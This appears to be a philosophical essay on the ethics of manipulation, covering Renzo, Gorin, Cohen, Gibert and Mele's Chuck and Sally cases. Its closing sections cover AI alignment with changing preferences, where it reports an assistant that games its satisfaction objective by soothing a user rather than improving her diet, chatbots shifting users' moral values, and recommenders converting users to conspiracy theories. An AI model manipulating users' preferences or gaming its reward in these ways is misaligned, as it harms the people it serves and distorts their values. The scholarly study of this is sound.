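They handle the case fairly well. If Irving falsely tells Tonya that her former partner has threatened her sister, Tonya stays away, as she has reason to, but she does so because of a threat that was never made. If he instead gets her to remember, vividly and accurately, the night she left, he may stir up feelings just as strong, but he has helped her attend to reasons that loneliness had led her to overlook. On Renzo's account, he has not manipulated her.

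The case is harder if Tonya saw this coming and asked Irving in advance to tell her anything, true or false, that would stop her from going back. When he invents the threat, she still acts for a reason that does not exist, so she falls short in the second way. But it is much less natural to say that he imposes his end on her, since he is carrying out her instructions. The loss of responsiveness remains even though the imposition is mostly gone, which suggests that Renzo's answer for paternalistic cases needs both.

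The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two other explanations of what is wrong with manipulating people for their own good. The first is the Kantian objection that manipulation, like lies and paternalistic coercion, deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. This objection easily covers the hidden car keys, but it does not explain what sets manipulation apart from the other two. The second is welfarist, meaning that it is based on how well people's lives go. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator who replaces their choices with his own probably lacks information that matters.

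On welfarist grounds, Irving may have done little wrong. Although Tonya knows her former partner better, Irving might judge the danger better than she can on a bad evening. But even those who think he was right to act may feel that an honest way of helping her would have been better. Renzo's account allows for that regret, because it implies that Tonya has a complaint even if Irving is right about her interests. So does the simpler explanation, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that Irving temporarily reduces her autonomy to increase it overall.

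### Harnessing with and without a loss

On Renzo's account, the same influence can both harness and undermine a person's self-guidance. Al's influence does both, because he uses Bianca's self-guidance for his own end and in doing so makes her respond worse to her reasons. In other cases, which can be called pure harnessing, an influencer uses someone's self-guidance without making it any worse.

Renzo describes soldiers who fire at their enemy from behind a row of civilians. This gives the enemy a new and real reason not to fire back, and an enemy who holds his fire has understood the situation correctly. The soldiers are exploiting his conscience, which is working as it should. Renzo notes that such cases count as manipulation only in a broad sense of the word, and he doubts that they are the same kind of thing as what Al does.

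The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives another case, due to Joel Rudinow. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist on duty realizes he is faking, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him anyway. The malingerer has turned the officer's agency against itself, but the psychiatrist has made no mistake and still does what he planned. According to the entry, it is correct to say that he manipulated them both. If so, Renzo's account of Bianca's case doesn't cover everything that people reasonably call manipulation.

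Even so, a conclusion about the psychiatrist would not easily extend to Ana in case (d), where the company picks the exercises that earn it the most and they teach her as well as any others. The malingerer gets the psychiatrist to do something she does not want to do, and the soldiers leave their enemy with only bad options. Ana's options are as good as they would have been if the company had never thought about advertising. She wants to learn Spanish, she does the exercises for that reason, and she learns it. She does not fall short in either of Renzo's ways, so on his account the company does not manipulate her. The company does use her agency for its own ends, but the piano teacher also uses her pupils' agency for her own ends.

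A different Kantian idea gives Ana more to complain about. Renzo's 2021 paper quotes Christine Korsgaard's view that a person can't make the end of an action her own if she doesn't know what it is, and so can't freely choose to contribute to it. Renzo doubts this shows that Bianca's reasons aren't her own, but it might still explain how the company could use Ana wrongly without making her reason any worse. If she has read the help page, she can contribute to the company's advertising income as freely as anyone who watches commercial television. But if the company hides how it chooses the exercises, she spends her evenings serving a purpose she has had no chance to accept or refuse. That gives her a real but modest complaint, which the company could answer by adding a sentence to the help page.

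The company could also manipulate Ana without teaching her any less. It might add a league table of invented rivals, so that after a few weeks she studies to stay ahead of them and hardly thinks about Spanish. Because the company has deceived her, she now does the right thing for the wrong reason. She still does as many exercises and learns as much from them, so measuring her Spanish would not reveal the manipulation.

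In case (c), where the exercises teach less, Ana has reason to do better ones. If she doesn't know how the company chooses, she does the worse ones because she assumes that it has her progress in mind, which is the first way of falling short. But Renzo counts this as manipulation only if the company means to make her fall short. He imagines Al telling Bianca, as an obvious joke, that Clint has a bomb. Esther overhears, takes it seriously and attacks Clint. Al was reckless to joke where Esther could hear, but he did not manipulate her, because he wasn't trying to mislead her.

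A company that sorts its exercises by revenue without considering what Ana assumes is more like the joker. A company that labels them "chosen for your level" to keep her from looking at other apps is more like Al with his false evidence. Ana would learn equally little in both cases. If she has read the help page and decided that slow lessons are a fair exchange for a free app, then (c) seems to be pure harnessing too, unless she is wrong about what she has reason to do.

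### Which reasons count

Whether she is wrong depends on what counts as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this as a general objection to accounts like Renzo's. Philosophers distinguish objective from subjective reasons, and moral from prudential ones, and it is hard to tell what these accounts imply until someone specifies which kind manipulation interferes with.

The relevant reasons can't be only those the target recognizes. Bianca responds faultlessly to the reasons she recognizes, so by that standard Al has done nothing to her responsiveness. The same would be true of every successful deceiver and their target.

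Renzo chose the reasons a person actually has. That works well for Bianca, since nobody doubts that she has reason not to kill an innocent man, but less well for Ana, because people could disagree about her reasons even if they agreed on all the facts about the app. If what she has reason to do in the evening depends on what she cares about, then she does not fall short in (c) if she knows that the lessons are slow and prefers a pleasant half hour to fluent Spanish. If speaking another language is worth more than a pleasant half hour whether she cares or not, then she does fall short, even though she is content, and an outsider may say so. But the outsider would need to be confident, because this judgment is open to Skwire's complaint about economists who see manipulation wherever people make choices the economists wouldn't make themselves.

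Because Renzo's account requires intention, its objective standard for reasons does not by itself make its standard for manipulation objective. Al knows that Bianca has reason not to kill Clint, but the app's managers may sincerely believe that a pleasant half hour is all that anyone should want from a language app. If they are wrong, they lead Ana away from her actual reasons without meaning to. Renzo's account does not count this as manipulation, much as Noggle's does not count the sincere racist as a manipulator.

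Another possibility is to count only the reasons that bear on the target's own good. Anne Barnhill's definition comes close to this, since it requires that the target fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against her self-interest. But if only the target's own good counted, the office employee would have no complaint when his colleague gets him to support the policy to please the boss, because pleasing the boss is good for him. Bianca could complain only about the risk to herself, although the worst thing Al has done is make her the killer of an innocent man.

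The standard is quick to apply to Ana's cases. She learns less in (c) and loses nothing in (d), so only (c) goes against her good. But a dull textbook also goes against her good, so to distinguish the company from the textbook's publisher, we would still have to ask whether the company got her to do the worse exercises by misleading her about her reasons for doing them.

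## Whether good reasons and endorsed motives clear an influence of manipulation

Noggle and Renzo both expect a manipulator to give, or try to give, the other person a false belief, a misplaced feeling, or a bad reason for a sound choice. Moti Gorin, in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), argues that a manipulator needs none of these, and that one person may be manipulating another even when he offers her only good reasons and sound arguments. If so, neither Ana's good progress in case (d) nor her being glad that she wants to learn Spanish clears the company of manipulation.

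### Manipulating with sound arguments

Gorin argues against the common view that manipulators always bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. These are her abilities to revise her beliefs logically, weigh her options by her own values, take in new information, and act on her judgement of what she has most reason to do.

Bypassing a person's rational capacities means influencing her without engaging them at all. In a case from Alfred Mele, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic called Beth into working harder. But most manipulators need the other person to think. Gorin imagines a candidate, privately very sceptical about God, who quotes Scripture at his rallies and relies on religious conservatives to infer that he is one of their own.

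"Subvert" is harder to define, and Gorin tries three definitions. On the narrowest, a subverter causes a state of mind that stops the capacities from working, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. This leaves out people who only exploit an existing weakness. For example, a doctor has decided not to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who is adamant that she wants it. He gets her to turn it down by truthfully quoting the fatality rate instead of the survival rate, and she still thinks well of him.

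Gorin therefore widens the definition to any process that keeps the capacities from serving their function, which is to help a person achieve her ends, given what she already believes and values. But a doctor could use the same wording trick to help a severely depressed patient reach the decision that fits her own considered judgement. Gorin calls this manipulation, though he doesn't think it even *pro tanto* wrong. In another case, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James presents him with the best arguments for atheism, hoping he will kill himself. Jacques reasons faultlessly from his own beliefs and does so.

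One might reply that Jacques was wrong about what makes life worth living, and that James exploited the error. On the widest definition, the rational capacities are meant to guide people toward what they have reason to do, whether or not they recognize it. This is close to Renzo's standard. Gorin answers with a case he calls Trust Me.

A man plans to tell an acquaintance a lie in two months. The lie is so outrageous that he doubts she will believe it, so he spends the two months earning her trust. He gives her sensible advice, settles questions with sound arguments, makes true claims she can easily check, and criticizes other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie.

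The acquaintance has formed true beliefs and made good choices. She has trusted someone who was reliable throughout and was never going to tell the lie that would have made her trust a mistake. Yet Gorin says that if she found his journal a year later, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

Noggle can reply that he defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do, and the man was trying to lead her astray but ran out of time. Gorin's other main case is harder to answer this way. Green runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she can't win a campaign centred on them. She asks polling experts which other policies are popular, adopts those, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so her voters had good reason to support her platform and did so for that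 reason. Most of them oppose what she then does about emissions, and many would presumably have voted differently if they had known her aim. This suggests that concealment contributes a good deal to our sense that she manipulated them.

Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", and concluded that they pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion, since a good reason can work just as well as a lever. What matters is that the manipulator doesn't care which kind he is using. In later work Gorin built a definition on this idea, which Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, quotes and criticizes. Manipulation, in Gorin's phrase, "deliberately fails to track reasons". One person manipulates another if he deliberately gets her to do something, without coercion, and one of these conditions holds:

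- He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason, but her reason is not what motivates him.
- Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets her to act on a different one.
- He uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music or a framing effect.

### Too many manipulators

The second condition applies to the man in Trust Me. It also applies to a shopkeeper who, wanting the sale, truthfully tells a customer that the more expensive boots will last twice as long, and it may apply to a coach who, mainly to keep his own job, urges a runner to train through the winter. Employers and piano teachers also draw on motives that people are glad to have, and few do it purely for those people's sake. Cohen adds that if all human beings are egoists, as many thinkers have believed, nearly everyone who gives good advice would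 be a manipulator.

Cohen is willing to say that coaches manipulate athletes and employers manipulate workers, and no doubt many do. But it would be odd to say that a coach manipulates a runner just because he is thinking of his job when he gives the runner sound advice.

Two of Cohen's cases show that the motive may do little to settle whether an influence is manipulative. In the first, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she could meet useful people there, while hoping that she will bring a friend he wants to go out with. Cohen sees no manipulation in this. In the second, David seeks Dina out, knowing that she is interested in him, and tells her the same thing for the same reason. Cohen considers this manipulative because David started the conversation and Dina is likely to read more into it than advice about networking. Gorin's definition does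 not refer to either of these facts.

We would have to narrow the second condition to count the man in Trust Me as a manipulator but not the shopkeeper. We might excuse an influencer who discloses his aim, one whose aim the other person accepts, or one who would stop if the other person's reasons turned out to be bad.

Disclosure works well for Gorin's cases. The man's plan would have failed if he had announced it, whereas the shopkeeper would lose nothing by admitting that she likes to sell boots. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. The test does not require influencers to actually disclose anything, which is an advantage because people have no general duty to explain their intentions to everyone they talk to.

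But some manipulators are open about what they want. Cohen mentions seducers, and the teenager who nags for a phone is another example. Others have no ulterior end to disclose. In one of Cohen's cases, Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree instead of looking for a job. He plans to do the same, but Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plan by keeping a straight face and a flat voice. Cohen thinks Michael manipulates her, although his advice is excellent and he gives it for her sake.

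The same case counts against the idea that a shared end rules out manipulation, since Michael and Rachel both want what is best for Rachel. A person can also reject an influencer's end without having been manipulated. A customer who dislikes the shopkeeper making a profit, but buys the boots because they are good, has no complaint about how she sold them. Accepting the influencer's end matters more to Korsgaard's worry about people who serve a purpose they have had no chance to refuse. That worry doesn't apply to a runner who knows that her coach's job depends on her results and doesn't mind, even if he sometimes manipulates her.

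Asking whether the influencer would stop comes closest to Gorin's idea of tracking reasons. An honest shopkeeper who notices that the boots pinch will say so, even if the customer is about to buy them. The man in Trust Me would have switched to bad advice if bad advice had won trust faster. On Cohen's similar reading of Gorin's third condition, the influencer treats the other person's having good reason as a constraint, and would hold back if that person had none. Most decent coaches and teachers accept this kind of constraint, however much they need the money.

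This way of narrowing the condition also divides case (d) into two versions, though Ana would do the same exercises tonight in both. In the first, the company picks the exercises that earn the most, and these happen to teach as well as any others. If a worse set earned more next month, the company would switch to it, and (d) would turn into (c) without any change of policy. In the second, the company refuses to use any exercise that teaches less and chooses among the rest by revenue.

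It seems strange, though, that whether the company is manipulating her tonight should depend on what it would do next month. A shopkeeper might be willing to sell bad boots but happen to have only good ones in stock. If she describes them truthfully, her customer has been lucky, but it is hard to point to anything she did to him. The man in Trust Me, by contrast, worked for two months to make his acquaintance believe that he cared about the truth. Perhaps indifference to someone's reasons becomes manipulation only when the influencer also encourages her to think that he cares about them, as the company would if it labelled its most lucrative exercises "chosen for your level".

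### Whether manipulation is a wrong of its own

According to Mitchell and Douglas (2024) in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Sarah Buss holds that manipulation need not undermine a person's autonomy, but she objects to a manipulator treating his target as "a character in his plot". He arranges how her story will meet his, and she has no such power over him. The objection is to this inequality, so it applies even if the target's autonomy is intact.

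Sophie Gibert goes further and rejects what she calls the Reasoning View, on which manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences someone's practical reasoning (her own summary, in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, 2023). She replaces it with a Reductive View. On this view, as quoted in Parmer's unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it influences a person's practical reasoning in a way that infringes one of her other rights against interference. This formula excludes influence that works by providing additional reasons.

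Gibert argues from cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse but seems to do nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties look cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness. A basketball player taunts her opponent about playing it safe to get him to take bad risks. A negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity until he surrenders, and owes him no apology.

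Parmer answers the last case by noting that the police owe the hostage taker no apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is wrong unless something special justifies it. That seems right. On the other cases, Parmer replies that people disagree about whether such tactics are acceptable, and that even if they are, the players and negotiators are competing under conventions that serve goods they all share, such as enjoyment of the game. Manipulation could then be wrong by default and still be permissible on a basketball court. This reply works better for basketball than for the shop, where the customer may not know that he is competing with anyone.

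Gibert also considers a case that seems to require a right against manipulation itself. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue doesn't want him. Gibert suggests that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, since Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have, and thinks it will be very hard to forbid misleading people while allowing manipulation. But a right not to be misled is not a strange one to propose. Parmer's stronger objection is that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and Gibert has to explain why so many of them misdescribe what happened to them.

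Renzo, who responds to Gibert in "Manipulation and Practical Agency" (2025), does not need to find a further right that Molly has infringed. On his account, she wronged Tom by using his ability to weigh his chances to make him misjudge them. But the basketball player does much the same to her opponent, who thinks about how to play and plays worse as a result. To call the player's conduct innocent, Renzo would have to appeal to something like Parmer's conventions or say that the wrong is real but too slight to matter in a game.

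### When persuasion is rational and still wrongs someone

Gibert's formula leaves out influence that works by giving reasons, and Gorin's best cases are all of that kind. Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion can be *pro tanto* wrong too, and their argument doesn't require calling it manipulation. They count it as rational persuasion when one person intentionally gets another to adopt an attitude solely by giving her reasons, and she adopts it because she recognizes them. A reason here is a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, so persuading someone with lies doesn't count.

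They identify several wrongs, none of which arises because the persuasion is rational. The persuader may interfere with the other person's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or lack the standing to persuade her.

Daphne knows that the shop round the corner is unexpectedly closed, but she wants Charles to think it is open. She reminds him that it is a weekday, that the shop is normally open at this hour, and that the opening hours on the sign in the window include the current time. All of this is true, and it is evidence that the shop is open. Charles reasons well from it, mistakenly concludes that the shop is open, and walks there.

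A politician can mislead people by choosing what to mention to whom. In an example from Mills, a politician talks to a working-class neighbourhood about jobs. He mentions his support for gay rights only to a gay and lesbian group, and doesn't tell them about his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills thought this acceptable, because nobody can cover everything in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician leaves out whatever would lose him votes, rather than choosing the topics that matter most to each audience. His listeners may therefore form a mistaken view of him, and he arguably treats them as tools for getting elected. Some philosophers use the term "rational manipulation" for giving good arguments while suppressing evidence. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) limits the term to persuaders who believe their conclusion and could justify it, which would exclude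 a politician who believed none of his promises.

A persuader can lack the standing to persuade someone even if she hides nothing and is right. Bertha has just learned that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, has excellent reasons for one option and presses them on her uninvited. Bertha can still ignore her, but Alice has made it harder for Bertha to think the question through in her own time and has implied that Bertha couldn't manage it alone.

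Mitchell and Douglas think all this is more likely online, where a persuader can reach huge numbers of people and choose the audience to suit the message. They are careful not to exaggerate the effects, and cite a study of Facebook advertisements before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas that found almost no effect on turnout overall, though advertisements about abortion raised turnout among women in competitive districts by 1.86 percentage points. In a reply, *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) blames the environment in which people encounter the arguments.

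### Manipulation by degrees

Cohen doubts that any definition will sort these cases correctly. Cohen's chapter *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept with typical features, none of them necessary. The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a standard case. Cohen lists ten, two of which concern the kind and the intensity of the influencer's intention. The others are that the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts her rational control, is not transparent, has a certain effect on her, acts for his own sake, makes her a pawn in his grand plan, and influences her where she has little expectation of influence.

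The man in Trust Me has several of these features, since he hides a plan that serves his own purposes and makes his acquaintance a pawn in it. The shopkeeper mainly has one, which is that she acts for her own sake. This explains why his conduct looks so much worse than hers, though both satisfy Gorin's second condition. But the list can't settle a close case. Cohen holds that we recognize manipulation by something like perception, so two people who agree about every feature of an influence might still disagree about whether it is manipulative.

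A high score would not show that the influence was wrong, either. The abstract of Cohen's *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* describes manipulation as often morally bad but not inherently so. According to Cohen's *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), manipulating people essentially means treating them as if they were machines, but this does not necessarily disrespect them. A man who keeps a straight face to help his friend past a compulsion treats her rather like a machine with a known fault, but he can do so out of respect for what she wants.

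### Verdicts on case (d)

Gorin's definition treats the two versions of (d) differently. If the company is guided only by profit, it manipulates Ana, because it believes she has good reason to do the exercises but isn't motivated by that reason. If it refuses to use any exercise that teaches less, then on Cohen's reading her reason helps to motivate it, and since she acts on that reason alone, the company does not manipulate her. A critic who cares only about disclosure or acceptance would find no manipulation in either version once Ana had read the help page and carried on.

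Renzo's account clears the company of manipulation in both versions. Buss would find no loss of autonomy. At most, Ana could complain that the company arranges her evenings to suit itself and she has no comparable influence over it, although she can always delete the app.

Gibert would ask which of Ana's rights the company had infringed. If the company is open about how it chooses, it doesn't seem to have infringed any, and Gibert could leave undecided whether the word "manipulation" applies. If the company hides this, Ana might appeal to the same right as Tom, but only if the company had led her to believe something false, since keeping quiet might not be enough to infringe it.

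Mitchell and Douglas have little to say about (d) as it stands, because a company that selects exercises isn't giving Ana reasons. It would be giving her reasons if it also sent her messages such as "Your listening is weaker than your reading", which may be true and a good reason to practise. But if the company sends every truth that keeps her on the app and never tells her the equally relevant truth that she would remember more after a day off, it is doing what the politician does, and Ana may end up with a mistaken idea of how best to learn.

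On Cohen's account, (d) clearly has one feature of manipulation because the company acts for its own sake. Without the help page, (d) also lacks transparency, and some people might see Ana as a pawn in the company's plans. But the company doesn't exploit a vulnerability or subvert her judgement, and someone who uses a free app with advertisements can expect it to try to influence her. One could therefore call the company mildly manipulative and see nothing wrong with what it does.

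## Endorsement that the influence itself has produced

So far Ana's wish to learn Spanish has been her own, since she had it before she installed the app and the company only made use of it. Suppose instead that she installed the app to pass the time on a train and had no interest in Spanish. The company rewarded her for coming back, gave her cartoon characters to grow fond of, and congratulated her on becoming a linguist. A year later she wants to learn Spanish and is glad that she wants to. She still passes Frankfurt's test, but the company has helped produce both the desire and her approval of it.

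An influence strong enough to change what a person wants may also change what she approves of wanting. Her approval is then another effect of the influence, so it isn't independent evidence in favour of the influence. It isn't evidence against the influence either, because good teaching has the same effect.

### Chuck, Sally and Natalie

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates the problem starkly with two fictional killers. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) uses them to compare theories of moral responsibility.

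Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly, so he freely set out to get rid of his reservations, and he succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her conflicting values and implanted Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, because the psychologists left her memory intact. On reflection, she correctly judges that it fits her values, sees no good reason to hold back, and kills him that afternoon.

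When they act, Chuck and Sally have similar values and may be equally able to deliberate and respond to reasons. Sally has even reflected on her desire and approves of it. Yet many people judge Chuck responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers. If they are right, we can't tell whether someone's endorsement represents her own view just by examining her mind when she acts. We also have to know how she came to have that endorsement.

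In a third case, Natalie was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house one night and changed her in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. Nobody planned the change. If Natalie is no more responsible than Sally, the psychologists' plan can't be what excuses Sally.

### Bypassed capacities and other people's plans

Bypassing views, as De Marco and Cyr call them, hold that Sally is not responsible because her new values bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her values. These views excuse Natalie for the same reason. Manipulator-focused views hold instead that Sally is not fully responsible because another agent manipulated her. They usually don't excuse Natalie, and their defenders are often happy to accept that.

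They are attractive because they can explain another of Mele's cases. A goddess who can foresee everything in a deterministic universe creates a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, and nothing ever bypasses his capacities. Bernie is exactly like him, except that Bernie's zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, and a bypassing view can't explain why.

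But manipulator-focused views have trouble when manipulators make mistakes. In one of De Marco and Cyr's variations, the psychologists mean to change someone called Hallie but have the wrong address and change Sally, who then kills George. No one intended her to do this, so a view that ties her excuse to the manipulator's intention implies that she is fully responsible, though she seems no more to blame than the original Sally. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive result. They claim that the cases favouring bypassing views extend well beyond those involving natural forces, like Natalie's storm, but not that manipulator-focused views face more problems than bypassing views.

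All these theories are about responsibility, and nobody would say that the storm manipulated Natalie. So it seems best to separate the lack of authority in Sally's approval of killing George from the fact that someone has wronged her. Natalie's approval carries no more authority than Sally's, but nobody has wronged Natalie. Bypassing is a good explanation of why their endorsements count for so little, but manipulation also requires an influencer.

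### Slow changes of taste

Most people change more like Ana than like Sally. Over ten years, for example, someone might come to prefer bitter coffee, long novels and friends who argue with her, without being able to say when any of these preferences formed.

Many everyday influences may bypass our capacities to some extent, so bypassing theorists can't hold that bypassing always excuses a person. Mele's example is Carl, who has given up snacks for six months but occasionally yields to an urge he could have resisted. If someone used subliminal messages to give him one extra urge a day, and he yielded to about one in twenty of them, it would be odd to excuse him for those snacks and blame him for the others. Bypassing theorists therefore add, roughly, that bypassing excuses only if the change it produces is significant.

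This handles Carl's case, but a slow change of taste may consist of hundreds of changes as small as his. If we judge significance step by step, a patient influencer could turn Sally into someone like Chuck over twenty years without any significant bypassing. But if we judge it over the whole period, advertisements, neighbours and the weather have given many ordinary adults tastes through significant bypassing too.

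Manipulator-focused views can handle drift that nobody planned, but they have trouble with ordinary influence between friends. Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame or praise for an act if another agent effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. De Marco and Cyr point out that, on this view, if a friend tells cranky Carl to eat a Snickers and he does, he is less to blame for eating it. Waller can say that the difference is tiny. But a woman whose friend talked her into hill-walking would also deserve slightly less credit for climbing her first hill, which seems wrong.

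Gideon Yaffe's version suits slow influence better. Yaffe imagines someone who confines a child to a dark room from an early age to make him docile towards a monarch. Another child grows up in similar confinement through misfortune. Both may become equally docile, but the captor would correct the first child if he began to stray, so that child has fewer lives open to him. A friend who suggests hill-walking and doesn't mind when the other person prefers to swim doesn't restrict that person's options in this way. Still, this can't be the whole explanation of cases like Sally's, because her psychologists could die as soon as they had finished and she would be no better off.

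Some gradual changes in a person have no single influencer. Marin (2025), in *Becoming oneself online*, considers people who spend much of their lives on social media and change in small steps, under so many converging influences that no one can trace the result to anybody's intention. Marin argues that we are who we become, and that nobody can judge from outside the person whether her new self is alien or authentic. Marin therefore looks at how much agency the person had in the change, for example whether she chose her new habits and how far she could cope with the ones she didn't want. If an environment predictably has the same effect on many different people, we can criticize the environment without deciding which of them are still themselves.

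### When to ask for endorsement

Someone who wants to keep endorsement as a test could ask for it at a better moment, most obviously before the influence begins. This gives the right result for Kind Sally, who would have been horrified by the psychologists' plan. But a fourteen-year-old who dreads a term of poetry would also refuse if she could, and at forty she may be grateful that she had no choice. Friends also give each other interests that neither would have asked for. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that people have regarded shaping desires as a proper part of moral education since Aristotle.

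People asked beforehand can also approve influence they would later regret. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would welcome an assistant that pushed him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it. A milder problem arises when circumstances change. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), systems that hold people to their past preferences fit the world less and less well.

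Asking afterwards gives the right answer about the poetry lessons and the hill-walking, but Sally also passes this test. So does Alice, a less sensational example in Carroll and colleagues' paper. She is worried about her health and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries is easier than improving her diet, so it soothes her worries and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

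Kanwal and Tran propose a test of this kind, which they call "reflective endorsement". The test is whether the person, judging by the preferences she ends up with, would think some readily available alternative had been better. They would also limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs.

Later regret, when it occurs, is useful evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, looks for users who later describe feeling "talked into" a moral position, as one sign that a chatbot has distorted their values. The user must also connect the regret to something the chatbot said or did. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it can't detect influence that the user never regrets. A short conversation may be enough to produce such influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an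 experiment in which short conversations moved people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shift persisted for 14 days. The paper adds that users might not be aware of the influence.

One possible test is to tell the person how the change came about and see whether she still approves. This works well when the influence has left most of her standards unchanged. Ana might be annoyed to learn how the company cultivated her enthusiasm, and might decide to take up the guitar instead. But Sally would judge the psychologists by Chuck's values, and might well thank them. The test can also rule out innocent influences. A man who discovers that he got his taste in music from a brother he now detests may disown it, even though the brother only played records in the next room.

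A more promising approach is to ask whether the person could have resisted or revised the change while it was happening, rather than whether she endorses it now. Sally and Natalie could not, because they were asleep, whereas the hill-walker could have stayed at home. However, a toddler can't resist learning to share her toys, and few people think her parents wrong her by teaching her. The natural solution is to also count later chances to resist or revise the change. A teenager can reject some of what her parents taught her by drawing on other things they taught her, but the psychologists left Sally with nothing she could draw on to reject what they did.

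Even with this repair, the test has counterexamples in both directions. Ernie passes because he had the same opportunities to revise his values as Bernie, but many people think the goddess's plan reduces his responsibility. The test also fails someone it should pass in a case adapted from another of Frankfurt's. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly monitors the hill-walker and would intervene if she were about to lose interest in hills. She never is, so he never intervenes. She could not have given up her taste for hills, but it is as much hers as it would have been without him.

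Those are strange cases, and the history test remains the most useful of the four for someone in Ana's position. It focuses on whether she ever had a good chance to notice that Spanish was taking up her evenings, and whether she still cares about enough other things that she could decide against it.

### Adding up the scores of a changing person

Carroll and colleagues put some of these tests into mathematical form. In their model, a system takes a series of actions, each of which may alter a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything in her that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R(θ, a) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a. She starts in state θ₀ and is in state θₙ after n actions. Judging by her initial preferences means adding up R(θ₀, a) for all the actions, and judging by her final preferences means adding up R(θₙ,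 a). Judging by her current preferences means adding up the scores she gives each action in the state she is in when the system takes it.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to any step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to any step at which it shows him a conspiracy theory. One showing is enough to convert him. After that he gives 100 points to every further showing, and −100 if the system leaves him alone. The totals for a system that always does one or the other are:

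| Judged by | Leave alone, two steps | Show, two steps | Leave alone, three steps | Show, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Current preferences | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final preferences | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

Leaving Bob alone is always better by his initial preferences, and converting him is always better by his final ones. If each step is judged by the preferences he has at that step, the answer depends on how long the system runs. Over two steps, his later enjoyment only cancels out his first displeasure, so leaving him alone is better. Over three steps, converting him is better. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come closest to this step-by-step standard.

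Relying on a person's initial preferences is also risky. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, acting on his initial preferences would mean keeping him one, and converting him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* requires AI systems neither to change people's values illegitimately nor to prevent legitimate changes.

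The same numbers also fit a different case. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman scrolling on her couch to work out, or leave her alone. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but exercise energizes her, and then she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people who sided with Bob's earlier self will side with this woman's later self. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the scores can reject the conspiracy theories and accept the exercise.

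Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under the most cautious rule, which they propose themselves, a policy is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards the person would hold in each state they could reach. In both stories, inaction is the only policy that passes. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so following the rule would probably mean doing nothing very often.

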